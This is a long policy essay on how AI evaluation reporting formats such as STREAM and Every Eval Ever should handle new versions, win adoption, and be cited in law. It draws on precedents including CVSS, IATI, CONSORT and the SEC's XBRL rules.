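Suppose a developer's 2025 model report meets 21 of the 28 criteria in STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests. Ignoring half points, it scores 75%. A later version of the checklist adds four criteria, on red-teaming for example, and the report meets none of them. Its score falls to 21 of 32, or 66%. A journalist could then report that the developer has become less transparent, even though its report hasn't changed.

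The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the same developer's 2027 report meets 20 of the original criteria and all four new ones.

| | Version 1 (28 criteria) | Version 2 (32 criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 report | 21 met, 75% | 21 met, 66% |
| 2027 report | 20 met, 71% | 24 met, 75% |

The developer's reporting got slightly worse on the original topics and much better on the new ones. Judging each report only by the version of the format in use when it was published hides these changes, because both reports score 75%.

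Whoever publishes the scores should give the number of criteria met as well as the percentage. A chart over time should use only the criteria that all the versions share. If version 2 rewrote three of the original 28 criteria, the chart would use the other 25. Publishing the result for each criterion would let anyone recalculate the scores.

The 66% also needs a label identifying it as a rescore of an old report, because it would be unfair to criticise the report's writers for missing criteria they couldn't have known about. The figure is still useful to readers who want to know how much the report leaves out by current standards. Rescoring is fairly easy with STREAM, which counts only what is in the model report, so the scorer needs only an archived copy.

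### How CVSS changed the severity of the same flaws

Computer security has faced this problem several times with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security teams, owns CVSS and released version 2 in 2007, version 3 in 2015 and version 4 in 2023. Version 3 had new formulas and questions, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something.

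Cisco compared the two versions' scores for 3,862 flaws disclosed between January and early October 2016. The average rose from 6.5 to 7.4, and 1,077 flaws moved from low or medium severity to high or critical. That made the high or critical group 52% larger, although the flaws had not changed. Some of the movement came from a change in the labels. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, shows that all scores of 7 and above were "high" in version 2, while scores of 9 and above are "critical" in version 3.

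The order of the flaws changed too, though less. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) studied 113 flaws with both scores. The average rose by 1.18 points, but a flaw's two scores typically differed by 1.52 points, so some scores must have fallen. The largest difference was 5.7 points. The correlation between the rankings under the two versions was 0.82 for the impact component of the score and 0.86 for exploitability, where 1 would mean the same order.

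Exploitability also kept its name while its scale changed. Its maximum was 10 in version 2 but is only 3.9 in version 3. Among the 113 flaws, the average fell from 8.26 to 2.89. Anyone who put the two averages on one chart would conclude that hacking had become much harder.

Version 4 of CVSS has caused confusion because only some organisations use it. Garrity, in *Critical CVEs, CVSS v4, and the Adoption Gap No One Talks About*, took the newest score for each flaw and found a slight dip in the number of critical flaws in 2024 and 2025. Fewer flaws were critical under version 4 than under earlier versions. But 49% of the flaws with a version 4 score came from a single publisher, VulDB, which consistently recorded no effect on other systems. When Garrity left VulDB out, the pattern looked much more like version 3's. A single source could easily skew AI results in the same way, since one source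 supplies most of the runs in Every Eval Ever.

Mend.io's *CVSS 3.1 vs CVSS 4.0* seems to show the opposite. The company, which sells security software, scored 81 million alerts sent to its customers under both versions and found that version 4 produced 27% more critical alerts and 18% more high ones. But Garrity compared different flaws scored under different versions, while Mend.io scored the same alerts twice and gave more weight to widely used software. Mend.io's method better isolates the effect of a new version, though its result applies to its own customers.

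Mend.io also suggested that companies whose contracts set repair deadlines by severity might want to use version 3.1 if they have a choice. An AI developer that could choose which version of a checklist to report would be similarly tempted to pick the one that suits it. The host should decide which version applies from which date.

The National Vulnerability Database handled its own changes well. It stopped giving version 2 scores to new flaws in July 2022, years after version 3 came out, but kept the old scores. It had earlier converted some version 1 scores to version 2, which it labels as upgrades and warns are approximate. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) used flaws with both version 2 and version 3 scores to try to predict the version 3 category, such as high or critical, rather than the exact score, for flaws with only version 2 scores. Predictions like these are useful for research, but a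 database shouldn't store them in the same field as a human analyst's score.

Microsoft (2025) used a simpler remedy. Before switching one of its security products to version 4, it warned customers that their overall exposure score would probably shift once and that the trend chart would show the shift as a single event. Charts of AI results could mark version changes the same way.

### The aid standard IATI

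The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) maintains a standard that governments and charities use to publish data on their aid spending. The standard's version numbers have two parts, separated by a decimal point. An update that changes only the second part keeps old files valid, but one that changes the first part may not.

Version 2.01, released in 2015, made several breaking changes. For example, the code for a disbursement changed from "D" to "3", and titles moved into a new element that could hold several languages. Each change had a good reason, but a program written for version 1 that added up all the "D" payments would find none in a version 2 file and could report that a donor had spent nothing. Publishers switched at different times, so for years anyone totalling aid across donors had to read both versions.

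IATI's change of codes still took much less work than the change in CVSS, because "D" and "3" mean the same thing and a short table can convert one into the other. No table can turn a CVSS version 2 score into a version 3 score, since version 3 depends on information that nobody recorded under version 2. IATI had that problem only where its own version 2 made optional facts compulsory. Maintainers who have to break compatibility should prefer changes that software can reverse and collect them into one release, so that everybody updates only once.

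### Frozen releases or continuous editing

A host can publish numbered releases that never change, or it can keep one text and improve it as needed. W3C and the WHATWG split over this choice for HTML.

The argument for frozen releases is that a statement such as "this report meets 21 of 28 criteria" is meaningful only if everyone can look up the same 28. Contracts and research papers also need a fixed text to refer to. The argument for continuous editing is that mistakes don't stay in the official text for years and nobody builds software for an outdated version. Keeping the format current matters more for AI than for most subjects. For example, a format designed before agents could hand work to other agents will have no place to record those handoffs.

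Continuous editing works for HTML partly because browsers still display old web pages, so the editors add features but seldom remove them. Also, hardly anyone needs to compare a web page from 2015 with one from today. People collect evaluation results to compare them, so each record needs to name a fixed version of the format.

A format can get most of the benefits of both frequent updates and stable versions. The maintainers could edit a public draft continuously and freeze a copy, say, every six months. Each record would identify the frozen copy it follows. New ideas could go into extension fields straight away and move into the schema at the next release if people used them. The host should limit how many frozen versions it supports for new records, perhaps to the current one and the one before it.

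Maintainers should save edits to a checklist's explanations and examples for the next release, as with changes to the rules, because the explanations tell people how to score. Version 3.1 of CVSS kept the formulas from version 3.0 and only clarified the definitions, so that two people scoring the same flaw would be more likely to agree. If the clarification worked, some scores must have changed. The same would be true of clarifying what counts as "describing the graders" in STREAM.

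### The cost of accepting mistakes

New versions accomplish little if the database accepts records that follow none of them. Early internet engineers advised programmers to be strict about what their software sends and tolerant about what it accepts. In RFC 9413 (2023), Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue that this tolerance does damage over time. If most programs accept a faulty message, its sender never learns of the fault. Other people copy it, and eventually every new program has to handle the fault to work with the rest, so the mistake becomes part of the standard without anyone approving it. Thomson and Schinazi recommend actively maintaining the standard and writing software that reports errors instead of quietly working around them.

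Every Eval Ever shows early signs of this. When evaluators didn't use a well-known testing program, people filled in the field for the program's name in many different ways, and in July the reviewers were still discussing whether to recommend "custom" or "unknown". Every program that reads the field now has to recognise all the variants, and as more programs do so, people have less reason to clean up the data.

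Thomson and Schinazi write about software that exchanges messages, where the sender can usually fix a fault and try again. Many people who published AI results years ago won't correct them, so a database that rejected every imperfect record would lose most of its history. The validator should therefore accept a record that honestly gives a fact as "unknown", but reject one with a misspelled field or an invented value. When the maintainers tighten a rule, the validator could warn people for six months before rejecting new records that break it. Old records would stay valid under the format version they name.

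## Getting evaluators and developers to use the format

Most evaluation formats are voluntary, and although a validator can keep bad records out of a database, it can't make anyone file good ones. Filing takes time that an evaluator could spend on the next test, and it mainly saves time for the regulators, buyers and researchers who read the record later. A format can therefore have almost no users even if it saves far more work than it creates.

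### When adopting a format pays

Evaluators do get something back, because every other organisation that uses the format publishes results they can compare with their own without cleaning the data first. In a simple model, an evaluator adopts the format if:

benefit per other user × number of other users > cost of adopting it

Suppose an evaluator needs 40 hours to adopt the format, mostly to rewrite the software that saves results, and each other user saves the evaluator half an hour of data cleaning. The evaluator breaks even with 80 other users. A converter that cuts the work to 4 hours lowers that number to 8. With no other users, adopting the format saves no time, so even a converter doesn't give anyone a reason to go first.

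Evaluators also differ in what adoption costs them. The table shows 105 invented ones, each still saving half an hour per other user.

| Group | Cost of adopting | Other users needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 founders | They file whatever it costs | 0 |
| 10 whose testing program already has a converter | 1 hour | 2 |
| 30 who must adapt the converter | 4 hours | 8 |
| 60 who wrote their own testing software | 40 hours | 80 |

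The group of ten joins because it needs fewer users than the five founders. That makes 15 users, so the next 30 join too. Growth then stops at 45 users because the last group needs 80. But all 105 would gain if everybody joined, since each would save 52 hours for at most 40 hours' work. To restart growth, the host would have to cut the last group's work to less than 22.5 hours or give them some other reason to join.

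The model treats all users as equally useful to each other, which isn't realistic. An evaluator that tests for biological risks gains little from the records of one that tests translation. A new format would probably benefit more from ten organisations that test the same models for the same dangers than from fifty whose results can't be compared.

### What made internet protocols succeed

Thaler and Aboba (2008) examined eight cases for the Internet Architecture Board in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218). They concluded that two things mattered most at the start: the protocol had to meet a real need, and early adopters had to benefit before everyone else joined. Free code and a freely available specification came next. Technical quality had little effect on early success, and many successful protocols would fail the IETF's own review today.

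Novell's IPX was arguably a better design for connecting computers than the internet's IPv4 when the two competed, but the US defence research agency had paid for a free implementation of IPv4, which others picked up. WAP, an early way to put web pages on mobile phones, failed. It came with royalties and a $27,000 entrance fee for taking part in its upkeep, and adding a new site often required the phone company's help.

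The closest parallel to evaluation formats is multicast, which saves capacity by sending one copy of a video stream to many viewers. Every router between the sender and the viewers had to support it, but it mainly benefited the application that sent the video. Network operators had little reason to bear the cost, and application makers found another way to deliver video.

| What helped protocols | How evaluation formats compare |
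|---|---|
| Those who pay also benefit | Mostly not. A developer that completes STREAM mainly helps outsiders. Researchers who both file and analyse results are an exception |
| Early adopters gain on their own | Yes for Inspect logs, which help an evaluator find faults in its own tests. Much less for Every Eval Ever, because a nearly empty database is of little use |
| Free code | Yes for Inspect and for Every Eval Ever's converters |
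| A specification anyone can read | Yes for the AI formats in use, but not for most ISO standards |
| Open maintenance | Partly for Every Eval Ever, not for STREAM |
| Good technical design | Uneven, but this matters little at first |

Thaler and Aboba found that open maintenance wasn't necessary for early success either. The protocol behind the web was openly maintained only after people were using it. But the study measured whether protocols spread, not whether they served the people who depended on them, so it doesn't show that a format's founders can leave governance until later. It also covers only a few cases, judged in hindsight. Its criteria allow a protocol five to ten years before it counts as a failure, so it is too early to call Every Eval Ever one.

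Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, adds that everybody has a reason to wait when the benefits depend on others joining. One remedy is to get competitors to move at the same time. Companies feared losing customers to rivals if switching to IPv6, a newer internet addressing system, broke the connection for some people, so the Internet Society coordinated a shared launch. Participants had earlier held a one-day trial, planning to switch back afterward, but some found no problems and kept the new system on.

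AI developers similarly fear that the first to disclose a weak test will get the bad headlines alone. A government institute could ask several developers to report their active safeguards and elicitation methods in the same month, for one round of models, with no obligation to continue. If one refused, readers would at least see that its rivals had reported theirs.

### How much use Every Eval Ever gets

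On 4 May 2026 the Every Eval Ever database held more than 200,000 results from 31 source formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The total of about 230,000 in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* isn't evidence of growth since then, because the tables that Batzner and colleagues published for May already add up to about 229,500.

Those totals measure how much data people have put into the format, not how many evaluators have adopted it. AlphaXiv, a site built around research papers, accounts for 71% of the runs and Hugging Face for another 12%. ByteDance's Seed laboratory, Google DeepMind and Amazon Science together account for 385 runs, fewer than one in 500, and somebody else may have copied and filed even those. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the list of sources. A few Drupal contributors chose the schema for their own tests, which is better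 evidence of adoption than thousands of results copied from papers.

The fields people fill in are a better sign of whether the records are useful. For each field, Batzner and colleagues calculated the share of rows with it filled in each of the 31 source formats, then averaged those shares.

| Field | Average share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
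| Number of samples behind the margin of error | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Randomness setting | 23% |
| Maximum length of the answer | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

The average gives a format with ten rows the same weight as one with 160,000. When every row counts equally, the service that ran the model is known for only about 2% of rows. If one format has 98 rows without this information and another has two rows with it, the average across the two formats is 50%, but only 2% of all rows have it.

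IBM Research reports the 2% for the service alongside "less than 25%" for the randomness setting without distinguishing between the two kinds of average. It also attributes both figures to model providers, though most of the rows came from other sources. Anyone tracking the format's progress should publish both kinds of average, with separate figures for results that evaluators submitted themselves. Otherwise, one large import from a well-documented leaderboard could look like a change in how people report.

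Every Eval Ever covers many models, but many of its records leave out the evaluation settings. Batzner and colleagues allowed partial records to get this coverage, and they acknowledge that developers and leaderboards may continue to omit the settings.

### Three model reports against STREAM

The best measurement of what developers disclose about dangerous-capability tests is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which graded reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as the criteria for human graders and for AI graders. The table shows the best-documented test in each report and counts every criterion the report met at least partly.

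| Report | Most criteria met on any one test | Details it gave | Details it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 11 of 20 | Human scores on a virology test, and a clear account of how it had altered another test | Confidence intervals on the virology test, and the effect of using an easier version of it |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 11 of 23 | Human scores on the virology test, and alarm thresholds for individual tests | Confidence intervals on the virology test, and an example from a private 33-question test on biological weapons |
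| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 5 of 19 | Confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores |

The missing details affected what readers could conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two models may have tied on the easier version only because neither could score much higher on it. OpenAI couldn't have followed this later recommendation, but a sentence on its choice of version would have warned readers.

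Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the three researchers added human expert scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Someone reading only the model report could see that the model was improving but not that it had reached expert level.

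For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the criterion partly or fully, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion. The researchers didn't know whether the companies had never thought of including these or had reasons to withhold them.

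All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison is a baseline and can't show whether the checklist has changed anything. The three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so to limit the effect of their own judgement, they had two people grade most tests separately, discussed disagreements, and sent the results to the companies for comment. They recommended repeating the exercise on later models, but no repeat seems to have appeared. Someone could repeat it on the late-2026 reports in a few weeks, which would give the first real evidence on whether developers use STREAM.

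### What journals achieved with CONSORT

Medicine has been trying to get researchers to use a standard reporting format for much longer than the field of AI has. In 1996, researchers and journal editors first published CONSORT (the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for reports of randomised trials. Many journals now endorse it.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials published in medical journals?*, pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. On 25 of 27 measures, reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was for allocation concealment, which prevents the staff enrolling patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. In endorsing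 journals, 45% of trials described it adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere.

Reporting was better in journals that endorsed CONSORT, but more than half of the trial reports there still didn't adequately describe a basic safeguard against bias. Some of those trials may well have used it. Some of the difference in reporting may not be due to CONSORT, since careful journals are more likely to endorse a checklist and to attract careful authors. Fewer than a tenth of the evaluations adjusted for such differences between journals.

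Enforcement seems to matter more than endorsement. Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts in high impact medical journals*, followed five leading journals before and after CONSORT issued guidelines for abstracts. In the two journals whose editors enforced the guidelines, abstracts immediately reported an average of 1.5 more of the nine items studied. The other three journals showed no such change. Comparing each journal with its own earlier trend gives stronger evidence than comparing journals at one moment, but two enforcing journals is a small sample.

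No journal editor oversees the AI reports that matter most, because developers publish their model reports on their own websites when they like. Conferences can influence academic evaluators, however. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy that encouraged authors to share their code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) found that about three-quarters of accepted papers then came with code, up from about half the year before, but it couldn't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the policy. A conference could ask authors for an Every Eval Ever record in the same way, and reviewers could check whether its settings were filled in.

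### Converters and a place on the model's page

Converters are the easiest way to get more people to use the format, and Every Eval Ever already has them for the three main testing programs. They make filing results less work, but they can't add facts missing from the original log. Thaler also warns that translation between formats often works when they differ in layout but almost never when they differ in meaning, as with the two kinds of perplexity.

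Another way to encourage adoption is to show results where people already look. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the scores stored with each model in Hugging Face's Community Evals automatically feed a leaderboard for each benchmark. This gives evaluators a benefit that doesn't depend on how many others have joined, which a new format lacks under the model of adoption.

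According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, an entry needs only the dataset, the task and the score. The benchmark's own page describes how to run the test, but people submitting scores don't have to prove they followed those instructions. If MMLU were on the list of benchmarks, both of LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores would meet the requirements.

The two projects have linked their formats to combine the visibility of Hugging Face's with the detail of Every Eval Ever's. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that writes the short Hugging Face entry from the full record and links back to it. The converter flags any different score already on the model's page for the same test, and sends nothing until a person approves. It handles four benchmarks so far. In the example entry, the number of worked examples shown to the model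 appears only in a free-text note, so anyone comparing settings still has to follow the link.

Posting scores on Hugging Face model pages has two weaknesses for dangerous-capability results. A page's owner can close a submission or hide a score, although the record stays in the Every Eval Ever database. The converter also can't post results for models without a Hugging Face page, which rules out most of the leading closed models.

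Evaluators can also earn a checkmark, but the two projects award it for different things. On Hugging Face, "verified" means the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, it means the organisation submitted the data through its own account. A developer that reports only its most flattering result, with no settings, can therefore earn the EvalEval mark. The coalition could make the mark much more useful by giving it only to records that state the testing program and its version, the settings, and the text sent to the model.

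### Buyers, funders and public grades

Buyers can persuade a developer to be the first to use a format by making it a condition of purchase, because the contract is worth having whether or not anyone else uses the format. A hospital could ask suppliers for a complete record of tests on the exact model version it would be buying. One hospital probably has too little leverage to persuade a large developer, so a group of hospitals would have to agree on the wording of the condition.

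Funders have more leverage over evaluators, since they pay for the work and usually want others to be able to use it. At $100 an hour, four hours of filing costs $400, or 0.2% of a $200,000 grant. The funder could hold back the last payment until the record passes the validator and the agreed settings are filled in. Both conditions are needed because an Every Eval Ever record can pass with most of those settings missing.

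Public grading puts pressure on developers that need neither grants nor approval. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, uses a mild form of it, listing the missing facts beside each score without giving grades, pass marks or rankings. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere started in 2023, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose and ranks them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

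The rise and the fall are both imperfect measures of the effect of grading, because in 2024 the researchers asked the companies to submit information, some of it previously unpublished, and in 2025 the criteria changed. Still, the rise suggests that companies will disclose more when someone asks them directly and publishes the answers, and the fall suggests that the effect may not last. For STREAM, annual grades for each criterion would be more useful than a single ranking, because they would show a developer which facts its rivals had reported and it had not.

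### Developers who gain from confusion

These levers all assume that a developer would report more fully if it were easier or better rewarded, but some developers may prefer results that nobody can compare. If a model scores 80% under a generous scoring rule and 70% under its rivals' rule, a common format would lower the score its developer can advertise by ten points. On a dangerous-capability test, full reporting could reveal that a reassuringly low score came from weak elicitation.

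The model of adoption should also include the harm from exposure. If exposure would harm a developer as much as 100 hours of extra work, and adopting the format takes 40 hours, the developer needs 280 other users to break even. A converter that cuts the 40 hours to 4 lowers that number only to 208, so the host could spend its whole budget on better software without persuading such a developer to adopt the format.

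It is hard to tell how common this is. Reuel and colleagues found 181 sets of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Many published scores would therefore look less certain if readers compared them with another organisation's. But honest differences in settings can explain the gaps, and OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed one of o3's tests, which suggests it was not trying to confuse readers.

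Comparability also helps some developers. Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, told IBM Research that more complete records could especially benefit small model providers. That is plausible, because a little-known company can't rely on its reputation. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately made a more general argument in 1981. The seller with the best product discloses its quality, the next best then has to disclose to avoid being taken for the worst, and so on. The argument requires buyers to notice when a seller withholds information. Readers of model reports often can't, because they don't know which tests a company ran and left out. A list of every dangerous-capability test the developer ran, even without the scores, would let readers see which results were withheld.

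If the developer still refuses to use the format, outsiders can test the released model and file the record themselves. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting by the developer alone was much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for tests of AI agents (15.1%). Outsiders can't test a model that the company hasn't released, or a version without its safeguards, so somebody with power over the developer has to require it to report those results in the format.

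### Finding out whether the format has helped

Even if everyone adopted a format, it might still not help people judge AI models correctly, which is its purpose. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) proposes a method for testing whether a standard achieves its aims. Julia Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote it under an agreement with NIST, which published it without necessarily endorsing it. She found very little earlier work on the question, partly because people often treat finishing a standard as the goal.

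The method starts with a theory of change, a written account of how the work should lead to the result. For an evaluation format it might run like this:

1. **Inputs:** maintainers' time and funders' money.
2. **Activities:** drafting the schema, writing converters and training evaluators.
3. **Outputs:** a published schema and a database of records.
4. **Outcomes:** more complete reports and fewer mistaken comparisons.
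5. **Goals:** regulators, buyers and others make better decisions about AI models.

Every Eval Ever's count of 22,235 models measures output, not whether the format helps people compare results. Its fill rates come closer to measuring that, but they can mislead too, because people may enter a default value in a new compulsory field. To measure it directly, the host could give regulators or hospital buyers pairs of results, some with full records and some without, and count how often they wrongly call two scores comparable.

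The evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Suppose that developers who adopted a checklist met 10 of 23 criteria beforehand and 15 a year later, while those who didn't adopt it went from 7 to 10. The best estimate of the checklist's effect is two criteria, because the adopters improved by five and the others improved by three without it. Comparing the adopters only with their own past, or comparing the two groups only at the end, would give five and overstate the effect.

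Lane stresses that organisations which choose a voluntary standard may differ from those which don't. Comparing how much the two groups change accounts for adopters starting out ahead, but not for the possibility that they were already planning to improve faster. For a format with enough applicants, a lottery would solve this. If 40 evaluators wanted free help with filing, the host could pick 20 at random to help first, compare the two groups' reports after six months, and then help the rest. There are too few leading developers for a lottery, so the host would have to compare each one's reports over time.

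Nobody has yet applied Lane's method to any standard, and Lane recommends a feasibility study first because a full evaluation can be expensive. Collecting the "before" data costs little, but it can't be done once the standard is in use. STREAM already has some of this data, because the grades for the spring 2025 reports show what three developers disclosed before the checklist existed. The host of a new format could grade a sample of current reports before it publishes the first version.

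## What happens when a law or regulator names a format

Converters, badges and public grades do little to sway a developer that wants to hide a weak test. A law can do more because it can penalize leaving the result out. As of December 2026, none of the main AI rules names a format for evaluation results. These rules list the topics a report must cover and leave the layout, units and most of the detail to the company. A regulator that wants comparable reports will eventually have to choose a format, and the wording of that choice will decide who can change the rules later.

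### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Developers can voluntarily sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must convince the Commission in some other way that they comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

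Before placing a model on the market, signatories send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. According to the law firm BCLP, the report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks. The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Random selection stops a company from sending only its most reassuring examples. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive details.

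The code is stricter about how companies test than about how they express the score. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of likely attackers. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also collected examples of what developers report, including "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in five about 83% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore both follow the code while one reports 30% and the other 83%.

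For simpler facts, such as a model's size and release date, the code's transparency chapter includes a fixed Model Documentation Form, which the law firm Sidley calls user-friendly. The code has no equivalent for evaluation results, where a form would help readers most. The AI Office could ask Anka Reuel for advice on one, since she worked on three of the existing formats and was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the safety chapter.

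California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that redacts something must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A format with the "kind of fact" and "reason" fields proposed above for withheld items would help companies describe and justify their redactions.

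*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. A "summary" of results could be a page of figures or a sentence stating that the risk is low.

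New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and so could probably adopt a format without another vote in the legislature.

The US federal government relies on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed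 to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of December. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

These minimum standards will govern how companies monitor their models, not how they report tests. None of the dates applies to completing an audit or publishing the auditor's findings. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open turning its measures into law. If Congress did that, it would be starting from a draft written by the companies being tested.

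| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the results | Who can change the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, with fines possible under the AI Act | The AI Office in full, the public in summary | The AI Office, with the experts and companies it consults |
| SB 53 | In force | The public, in summary | California's legislature |
| RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The public, in summary | New York's legislature, and the department through its rules |
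| White House accord | Voluntary | Each company's board | The companies and the White House |

### Four ways to cite a format

Suppose legislators require every large developer to file a machine-readable record of its dangerous-capability evaluations, using a schema with a mandatory field for the safeguards active during the test. A year later, the developers persuade the organization that hosts the schema to make that field optional. The way the law cites the schema determines whether they can then leave it blank.

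| How the law cites the schema | Effect of the host's change | Who can really change the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the fields into its own text | None | The legislature, or an agency with power to amend the list |
| Cites one dated version | None, because the old version still applies | Whoever can update the citation |
| Cites whatever version is current | Developers can leave the field blank at once | The host |
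| Treats use of an official standard as evidence of compliance | None until the regulator recognises the new version | The standards body and the regulator together |

Copying the fields into the law gives the public the most certainty, but legislatures are slow to correct mistakes. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission amend the annex that lists what developers must document, including their evaluation results, criteria and metrics. The European Parliament or the member states can block an amendment by objecting, but in practice officials rather than elected politicians will keep the list up to date.

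Citing a dated version of a format protects the public if an interested party takes control of the organization that hosts it. US federal rules can incorporate only a particular edition of an outside document, and later editions don't count until the agency amends the rule. But the cited version can become outdated. For example, US workplace safety rules still cite industry standards from the 1960s and 1970s. A law that had cited Every Eval Ever's schema in July 2026 would have fixed version 0.2.2, which can't distinguish a single benchmark from an average of several. Developers would have had to keep filing in that version while everyone else moved to later ones.

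A law that cites whatever version of a format is current avoids this problem, but it gives a public power to the format's private host. The host's maintainers could create or remove a legal duty by editing the format, without any official's agreement. Courts in several American states have rejected references of this kind for that reason. Such references also give companies that ignored the format when it was voluntary a strong reason to fill the committee's meetings once it is compulsory.

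The European Union prefers to treat a standard as evidence of compliance with the law. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply. It may choose another method, but it has to prove that the method is as good, and few companies take that risk. Under the AI Act, the code of practice fills the gap until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. If the standards bodies fail to deliver one, the Commission can write its own specifications, which is a useful threat when companies are stalling a committee.

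Governments can also name a format when they buy AI products. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a US memo of September 2024 that told federal agencies to put testing duties in their contracts and to make vendors hand over the results. The next administration rescinded it within a year. A purchasing rule like this is as easy to withdraw as to issue, so a format that depends on one could lose its main users after an election. Buyers do need some protection of this kind, though. Ho and colleagues report that a law school nearly signed a licence that barred it from any "test or review" of the AI product it was paying for.

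### How the SEC made companies tag their accounts

The best precedent for a compulsory format is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on company accounts. In 2009 the SEC began requiring listed companies to file accounts in XBRL, a computer language that attaches a tag, such as "Revenues", to each figure. About 500 of the largest companies started that year, other large companies followed in 2010, and the rest started in 2011.

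Three bodies share control of the format. XBRL International, a non-profit consortium, maintains the language. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, has maintained the list of tags since 2010. The SEC runs the database and the software that checks filings, and publishes the manual that filers must follow.

Each year FASB publishes a draft revision of the tags, takes comments and issues a new list, and the SEC decides whether to accept it. The SEC's rule requires companies to use the most recent list specified in its manual, so a new list binds nobody until the SEC adds it to the manual. Specialists therefore write the tags, and a public agency decides whether they become binding. FASB's funding is also secure. A 2002 law makes listed companies pay a fee based on their size, so a company can't withhold money because it dislikes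 a new tag.

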